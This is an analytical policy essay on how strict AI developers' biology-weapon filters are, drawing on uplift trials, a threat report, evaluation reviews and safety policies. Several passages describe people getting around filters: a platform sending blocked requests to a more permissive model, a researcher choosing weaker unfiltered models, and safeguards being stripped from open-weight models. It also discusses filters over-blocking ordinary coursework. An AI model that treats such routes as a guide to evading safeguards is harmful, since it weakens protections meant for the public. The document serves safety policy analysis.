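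Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards, and conclude that current safety techniques hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure comes from an automated analysis of what participants wrote, mostly in free text. After each task, participants answered questions about where they got stuck and when the model was unhelpful, but none of the questions mentioned refusals. Someone who never triggered a safeguard would have had nothing to report. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, the first Claude model with a biology filter, and the 89.6% figure doesn't separate filters from trained refusals. It is reasonable evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely hindered these tasks, but very weak evidence about the filters of late 2026.

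A filter's catch rate can't replace the missing experiment either. Suppose a filter has a 90% chance of blocking each prohibited request, independently of the others. A novice who makes ten such requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, but only a one in ten billion chance of getting all ten. How much uplift the filter removes depends on whether real weapons work is closer to needing any one of the answers or all of them, and on whether the novice can find the blocked answers elsewhere.

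A trial large enough to measure a filter's effect would be expensive. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 76 or 77 people in each group. If an unfiltered model doubled that trial's 6.6% completion rate and a filter removed the whole gain, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the filter's effect. They would need about 1,100 in each to distinguish a strict filter that removed the whole gain from a lenient one that removed half of it.

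The tasks used in these trials can also make the results misleading. For safety, researchers give novices harmless tasks that resemble dangerous ones, but a well-designed filter should allow harmless tasks. A narrow filter might therefore look useless, while a broad one looks effective because it blocks ordinary biology. The developer could solve this by retraining a copy of the filter to treat the harmless tasks as forbidden.

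A written test would be much cheaper. With accuracy at 5% without help and 17% with it, about 100 independent answers per group would be enough to detect a filter that removed all the uplift. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so the real number would be higher, but any company that runs a filter could still easily run the test. It would show only whether the filter removes help with written answers, which no one has shown so far.

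Such a test could also compare different responses to a flagged request. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers often deter people better than refusals, because a determined person who is refused knows to look elsewhere. The laboratory trial gives this some unintended support, since wrong answers wasted a lot of people's time. But a filter that deliberately gave wrong answers would also mislead any vaccine researchers it flagged by mistake, who would have no way of knowing.

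### Five cases from Anthropic's users

The best public evidence from real use is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. It describes five cases in which scientists in regions Anthropic doesn't serve used Claude for research that could support weapons development.

| Research | What the biology filter did |
| --- | --- |
| A grant application for work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Blocked the requests |
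| Several weeks of planning for bird flu experiments | Kept the work on Anthropic's weaker models |
| A grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox | Allowed it |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Allowed most of it |
| The redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Allowed most of it |

In the chikungunya case, the filter worked as Anthropic intended, and the alert led to an investigation and bans. But the research continued. The platform the scientists were using later sent such requests to a competitor's more permissive model, and Claude helped edit some of the project's written results. The filter blocked one source of help at one stage, and nobody outside the project knows whether that slowed the work.

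The bird flu case comes closest to a public observation of a filter reducing uplift. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because the filters on more capable models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical, and substantially less than a more capable model would have given. That is plausible, but the estimate is the company's own and has no comparison group. The researcher also exchanged thousands of messages with the models, so presumably found them useful.

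Anthropic says it deliberately allowed the venom and toxin work because the filter was meant to keep novices from making known weapons. The filter also allowed the smallpox-family application because its goal was to weaken a virus. A filter as broad as Fable 5's would probably have flagged all three projects.

The stricter filter might not have prevented much, because the blocked questions would have gone to Opus 5, which drafted the smallpox-family application, from its central hypothesis to its statistics, in about an hour. That user would have lost only whatever Fable 5 could have added to Opus 5's draft.

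The people involved were working scientists, so these cases are not direct evidence about novices. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names partly because their aims were uncertain. The cases show that some trained scientists want these models enough to get around regional restrictions, and that a filter can influence which model they use.

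Novices could be missing from the report because the filter stops them at their first question, because investigators don't recognise them, or because hardly any of them try. The five cases don't show which explanation is right, since Anthropic chose them as illustrations. In a wider review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. That gives some sense of how common worrying work is among scientists linked to those institutions, but not among novices.

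"Limited" uplift for an expert also doesn't mean limited uplift for a beginner. Help with study design that saves a virologist an afternoon might let a novice do work they couldn't do alone. But the virologist would notice a wrong answer, and the laboratory trial suggests that novices often don't.

### When another model gives the same help

The chikungunya case is a real example of an old objection to strict filters. If one company's filter sends people to another company's model that helps them just as much, the filter has inconvenienced scientists and prevented very little.

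To see when this is right, suppose that 1,000 people try to make a weapon. Fifty would succeed using the strict company's model without its filter, and 10 would succeed using only the internet. These figures are invented, and the example assumes that the filter works perfectly.

| What the blocked people do | How many succeed | Successes the filter prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All use only the internet | 10 | 40 |
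| All switch to a much weaker model | 15 | 35 |
| All switch to a slightly weaker model | 40 | 10 |
| All switch to an equally good model | 50 | 0 |
| Half switch to an equally good model, half use only the internet | 30 | 20 |

The objection fully holds only in the fourth row. The alternative must be as useful for the dangerous task itself, and its safeguards must be weaker or removable. People must also know about it, be able to use it, and be able to switch quickly without exposing themselves to detection.

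Some open-weight models of mid-2025 scored nearly as well as OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 1.2 percentage points lower, and that open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On this measure, someone who could run one of these models had little to gain from getting past a filter on the closed one.

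The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent general benchmarks. If biology follows the same pattern, a filter on a leading model mostly delays access to the newest help by some months, until an open-weight model, whose safeguards can be removed, can offer something similar. To maintain the gap after that, the developer has to rely on a filter on its next model. A delay of several months is much more useful if governments use it to improve defences against outbreaks.

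Hosted models are easier to access than downloadable ones. Using another company's chatbot takes minutes, while running a large open-weight model takes suitable computers and some skill, unless somebody else hosts it. The scientists in the chikungunya case had a platform operator to switch models for them. A novice working alone might not have that help. The last row of the table still shows 20 successes prevented because some people give up or go back to the internet.

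Defenders of strict filters reasonably reply that the objection fails while the strict company's model is the most capable, because the filter then blocks at least the extra help that no other model can give. But this reply depends on what the model can do in a particular task, not on its overall rank. If an older model can already explain a routine procedure well, blocking the best model from explaining it prevents nothing. A filter justified this way should concentrate on what only the best model can do.

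A leading developer can also lose its advantage through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's threat report describes unauthorised distillation campaigns by several Chinese companies. In Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way could acquire dangerous biological abilities even when the copied conversations contained little biology. A biology filter can't prevent that because it wouldn't flag those conversations. Anthropic competes with these companies and has an interest in the finding, but if the finding is right, strong filters on biology alone won't preserve a lead in biology for long.

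Two companies with equally good hosted models could together prevent a great deal by filtering, even though each can use the other's leniency as an excuse. In the example above, if both companies filter perfectly and the next-best model is the much weaker one, only 15 of the 1,000 people succeed instead of 50. Each company should therefore compare its model with the best one that people can use without an effective filter, which may be much weaker than the best model on the market.

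OpenAI used a version of the substitution argument when it assessed gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives extra weight to differential harm, meaning the harmful ability that a release adds to what existing technology provides. This is sensible for a single decision, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns that small increases can add up. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer could call its own contribution minor, even though the total risk would have risen by 63%.

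People can run open-weight models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer without a filter. For these models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that prevention has to start earlier, in training, and extend to the rest of society. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one such societal control, and Anthropic supports it. A supplier can check an order without knowing which model, if any, helped the customer write it.

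## Why the developers' filters differ

No published experiment shows how much uplift a given level of strictness removes, so developers have to set their filters on other grounds. They may differ in how dangerous they judge a model to be, which potential attackers they worry about, what they can do with a blocked request, how well their classifiers work and how much they cost, how soon they want to release, and how much they want life-science customers. They also have no common standard to follow.

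Companies differ in most of these respects at once, so it is hard to tell which differences matter. The clearest comparison is within Anthropic, which ran a fairly narrow filter on Opus and a very broad one on Fable during the same months of 2026.

### One company with two filters

In the small test of 120 exam questions, Opus 4.8 answered all of them and Fable 5 blocked 43. Anthropic built both filters, so a cautious company culture can't explain the difference. The formal thresholds can't explain it either, because Anthropic judged that both models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

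The table shows which proposed causes differed between the two models when Fable launched in June. "Stated" means a developer has given the cause as a reason, "inferred" means documents or test results suggest it, and "conjecture" means it fits the facts but has no direct support.

| Proposed cause | Basis | Different for Opus and Fable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged capability | Stated by Anthropic | Yes |
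| Feared attacker | Stated by Anthropic | Yes |
| A weaker model to fall back on | Inferred | Hardly, since Opus had older models below it too |
| Classifier quality | Stated by Anthropic | Yes, because Fable's wider scope was new |
| Computing cost | Conjecture | Unknown |
| Release timing | Stated by Anthropic | Yes, because only Fable needed a filter that wasn't ready |
| Life-science customers | Conjecture | No |
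| No common standard | Inferred | No |

Capability, attacker, classifier quality and timing all changed together, so the June comparison can't separate their effects. Later events separate them a little. In August, Anthropic loosened Fable's filter although the model was no less capable. In September, after the rush of the first launch, it put Fable's safeguards on Opus 5.5, which performed nearly as well as Mythos 5.1. In November, Fable 5.2 was more capable than its predecessor but blocked about 40% fewer biology requests.

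Different parts of the filter probably have different causes. The block on virology, toxicology and molecular design has followed the models' capability, since it spread to Opus once Opus had nearly caught up. The extra block on coursework and medical questions seems to have depended on the classifier, because it shrank while the models improved. The evidence for this is a handful of decisions, known mostly from Anthropic's own account.

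Culture may still explain some of the differences between companies. Even with the narrower filter, Opus 4.8 refused far more of BioTIER's restricted questions in May than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Anthropic might have a more cautious culture, or it might estimate a higher L, the expected loss from answering an attacker. A comparison within one company can't distinguish these explanations.

Some differences may not reflect any judgement about danger. Constantin reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run for 11 months on contractor platforms through which roughly 50,000 people had access. These people could use the same models as customers, so the models' capabilities do not explain why the filter was missing.

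### How much room the capability tests leave

Developers' filters may differ because developers judge danger differently, as well as because their models differ. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, a review of eight developers for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) found that the tests leave a lot of room for judgement.

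Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had largely saturated two of the three most common sets, scoring too close to the top for the results to separate them. They had not saturated the third, SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, but they had passed the expert average on it.

Ho and Berg point out that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that could help a novice has a 99% chance of scoring high on a test, and a model that couldn't has a 90% chance. After a high score, a developer that initially saw a 5% chance that its model was dangerous should raise its estimate to 5.5%, and one that started at 50% should move to 52%. The two developers would still disagree about as much as before.

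Developers often disclosed too little about the other tests to settle such a disagreement. In one of Anthropic's planning trials, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company's threshold for significant extra risk was five times that baseline, or 125%. Ho and Berg could not tell whether scores could go above 100%. They accept that some secrecy keeps dangerous details from attackers, but disclosing a scoring range would pose little danger.

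The amount of testing also varied. Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, compared with four from OpenAI for o3 and o4-mini. The review found no published information on whether xAI had run any, though xAI has since reported results. Developers rarely ran their private tests on each other's models, so nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore reach different judgements just because they ran different tests.

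Ho and Berg still concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating its ASL-3 protections. The evidence made it plausible, but did not show, that models could enable amateurs to build weapons, so Anthropic couldn't rule out the risk. This is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it also shows that the data left much of the decision to judgment. Ho and Berg wanted laboratory trials, and the results of the large trial published in 2026 were consistent with a wide range of effects.

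Similar problems affect the higher threshold. Outside reviewers of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model probably had not reached CB-2, but they criticised how the company reached that conclusion. It relied heavily on the judgement of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Even if three experts all agree, up to about 70% of similar experts might disagree with them.

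The reviewers also suspected that one automated test, on modelling and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given outside groups a near-final version to assess for other dangers.

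If the model did get too few resources, its real ability is higher than its score, which favours a broader filter. But the evidence isn't enough to determine how much broader the filter should be. OpenAI had a similar protein-design result for Astra and kept its existing safeguards.

The best-supported explanation for the difference between Opus's and Fable's filters is that their developer judged the two models' capabilities differently. When filters differ between companies, it is harder to tell whether the models' capabilities differ or only the companies' judgements of them. Testing both companies' unfiltered models on the same expert tasks would help to answer that.

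### Novices and skilled teams

The developers' written thresholds mostly describe similar attackers, so they don't explain why the filters differ so much in strictness. Nine of the twelve safety policies METR compared contained capability thresholds. The lower biology thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic both concern people with basic technical training, and Amazon's concerns anyone who isn't an expert in the subject. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes a person with introductory biology experience.

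The filters differ because some developers worry about skilled attackers as well as novices. A novice trying to make a known weapon needs explanations that most virologists don't, so a filter can focus on blocking those. A skilled team is more likely to ask why an experiment failed or which protein variant to try next, as any research group would. To deny the team this help, a filter has to deny it to every user the developer hasn't verified.

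Anthropic has said that well-resourced groups and state programmes were among its reasons for Fable's broad filter. An earlier version of its policy already had a higher threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs", but Anthropic had since come to think its models were getting close to being useful to such groups. It is therefore hard to tell whether filters differ because developers fear different attackers or because their models differ in capability, since a developer has little reason to filter against experts until its model can help them.

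The type of attacker also explains less about how strict OpenAI's filter is. OpenAI's High rating is about novices, but its monitor blocks practical help with growing or modifying viruses, even for vaccine work. A policy aimed at novices can still restrict professional research if the same instructions would help both groups.

### What a weaker model changes

Sending blocked questions to an older model reduces the harm from wrongful blocks but also makes correct blocks less useful, because attackers get the older model's answer too.

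In the decision rule from the first section, c is the cost of a wrongful block. Let f be the share of an answer's value that a legitimate user still gets from the older model, and g the share of the help that an attacker still gets. When L is much larger than c, the developer should block a request if its probability of being harmful, p, satisfies

p > (1 − f) × c / ((1 − g) × L)

Suppose a student gets 95% of the value from the older model (f = 0.95), while an attacker asking the same question gets 50% of the help (g = 0.5). Then (1 − f) / (1 − g) is 0.05 / 0.5, or one tenth, so the developer can justify blocking at one tenth of the probability it would need without a fallback. If the legitimate user is instead a protein designer who gets only 50% of the value, the ratio is 1 and the fallback doesn't justify a stricter filter.

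A fallback therefore justifies over-blocking schoolwork much better than it justifies over-blocking research. This fits Fable's launch, when Anthropic could block nearly all biology and still give students good answers.

However, every large developer has older models that could answer blocked questions, and xAI chooses not to use its own this way. Anthropic could have put a broad filter on Opus 4.8 and sent blocked questions to Opus 4.7, but it didn't. A good fallback model makes a strict filter less disruptive for users, but it doesn't give a developer a reason to want one. The decision to be strict could also come first, since a company that has already decided to block most biology questions needs somewhere to send them.

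### Better classifiers, cost and the launch date

Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, so it launched the model before its classifier could reliably separate coursework from dangerous research. It blocked both at first and loosened the filter later. But a tight schedule doesn't always lead to a strict filter. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, and in May its safeguards still let it answer most of BioTIER's restricted questions. Its filtering was much stricter by July. How a developer handles an unfinished filter seems to depend on whether it worries more about blocking harmless questions or answering dangerous ones.

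Google's tighter filter barely changed Gemini's answers to BioTIER's harmless questions, so a stricter filter need not affect harmless users much. Better classification can take more computing, though. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers account for around 5% of its total cost of running models for users. OpenAI has said that safety reasoning can take up to 16% of its computing during the rollout of a new model. That figure covers much more than biology, so it doesn't show that OpenAI spends more than Anthropic on biology filters.

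If classifiers account for 5% of the cost of running its models, a company that spends $1 billion a year on running them could save $50 million by removing the classifiers. Other people would suffer most of the damage from an attack. In his January 2026 essay, quoted in Zvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which companies drop their classifiers to cut costs. He noted that some companies had none and that the others were not required to keep theirs.

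Cost could also lead a developer to make its filter cruder rather than remove it. A quick check for anything biological is cheap, whereas OpenAI's second check, which spares most harmless conversations, needs a slower model. No developer has said that it chose a broader or narrower filter to save money, so this is conjecture. Cost should matter less as cheaper designs spread.

### Life-science customers

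Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine. It also runs its own biology laboratory and wants scientists as customers. A drug company may switch to a competitor if the filter keeps blocking its requests, which gives Anthropic a reason to loosen the filter.

A strict public filter makes special access more valuable. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers more permissive safeguards on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and OpenAI has its own programmes. A company could profit from blocking researchers by default and selling a looser version to those it has checked. It may also fear that a single attack traced to its model would cost it more than all its biology customers are worth.

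The order of Anthropic's changes is weak evidence against a simple commercial explanation. The August update mainly helped patients, students and healthcare workers, while drug developers stayed blocked. A company seeking pharmaceutical revenue would presumably have helped drug developers first, unless it planned to sell them verified access. Anthropic's interest in pharmaceutical customers was also the same when it filtered Opus narrowly and Fable broadly, so commercial interest alone can't explain that difference. Its effect on differences in strictness between companies is unknown.

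### What the policies and laws fix

All twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for safeguards on how people use a model. The tests those safeguards have to pass are mostly qualitative. This is what five of the policies required as of December 2025:

| Developer | Test for its safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get consistent, greatly helpful information |
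| OpenAI | Each safeguard has a threshold for how effective it must be |
| Google DeepMind | The increase in the likelihood of severe harm is down to "an acceptable level" |
| Meta | Mitigations bring the risk down to a moderate level |
| xAI | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |

Only xAI's row contains a number, and xAI has since dropped it. OpenAI's policy calls for thresholds but doesn't set a common value for them. None of the five tests limits how many harmless requests a filter may block. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan for Opus 4 called for classifiers that block "uses of concern", which could be read narrowly or broadly.

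The law has done little to narrow these choices. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to treat chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a systemic risk. These companies must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon as one way this could happen.

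These provisions mainly cover how a company assesses a model. Those METR quotes don't set a filter's scope, a maximum miss rate or a maximum rate of wrongful blocks. One company could block only BioTIER's catastrophic tier while another also blocked the dual-use tier, and both could satisfy the provisions.

California's approach might even discourage precise targets, because it is much easier to tell when a company has broken a promise to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions than a promise of "appropriate" filtering. xAI removed its target after the law took effect, but there is no evidence that the law was the reason.

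Amodei recalls that it was hard to persuade most policymakers to move beyond a laissez-faire approach while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer product. The lack of a standard explains why developers' filters can remain so different, but not why Anthropic's are the strict ones.

### Should there be a common standard?

A standard could specify how developers measure their filters or how strict the filters should be. A measurement standard is much easier to defend, because a company can report its error rates without agreeing with anyone else about L.

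Most of GovAI's seven recommendations concern measurement and reporting. It wants developers to use shared tests, break the results down by type of biological risk, and report how often they block harmless prompts. It also wants them to specify how their safeguards will strengthen as a model becomes more helpful within the same capability tier. If Anthropic had published such a schedule before June, outsiders could have checked whether Fable's filter followed it.

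Some of the work towards shared tests has been done. BioTIER includes both harmful and harmless requests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed STREAM, the reporting checklist for capability tests, in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that each contained useful details missing from the other two. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has helped set up a working group on capability testing with experts from China, the EU, the UK and the US. Agreement on capability tests would remove one source of disagreement, but filter tests would still be needed.

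The case for a common minimum is that the public shouldn't have to rely on each company's goodwill. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* makes this argument with an example from cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a powerful model so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. When Fable came out, officials who were worried about its safeguards had no established process to follow, so they improvised. A minimum would also make it harder for a company to justify lenient filters by pointing out that its rivals' filters are lenient too.

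The main objection to a minimum is that it might be wrong, outdated or unenforced. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that international committees on biotechnology misuse have struggled with inadequate funding, weak enforcement and the speed of AI progress. Gemini's filtering changed greatly in about two months, much faster than most regulators work. Developers could also train their filters to do well on a fixed set of test questions and miss everything else. And if the minimum were the only requirement, as with xAI's old target, a filter that blocks all biology would pass.

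Letting developers use different filters avoids locking in a mistake. A weak model doesn't need a filter as strict as Fable's, and different choices produce evidence about what works. Amodei wants transparency requirements first, then more precise laws once risk thresholds are clearer. Anthropic's policy proposal would let a government agency help keep guidance current, with legal checks on the agency's discretion.

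The objection to this approach is that the companies run the experiment while other people bear much of the risk. Outsiders also learn little from the differences unless companies publish comparable results, and at present they mostly don't. Zvi agrees that transparency is a fine place to start but asks what policy should come next. He expects it will soon make sense to require some defences by law.

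For now, there is a strong case for testing all developers' filters in the same way, but only a weak one for requiring them to be equally strict. Nobody knows how much more uplift a strict filter removes than a lenient one, so a regulator that set a required level today would be guessing, much as the companies are. It could still require developers to report how often their filters block harmless requests and how often they miss dangerous ones, using shared tests that are regularly updated.
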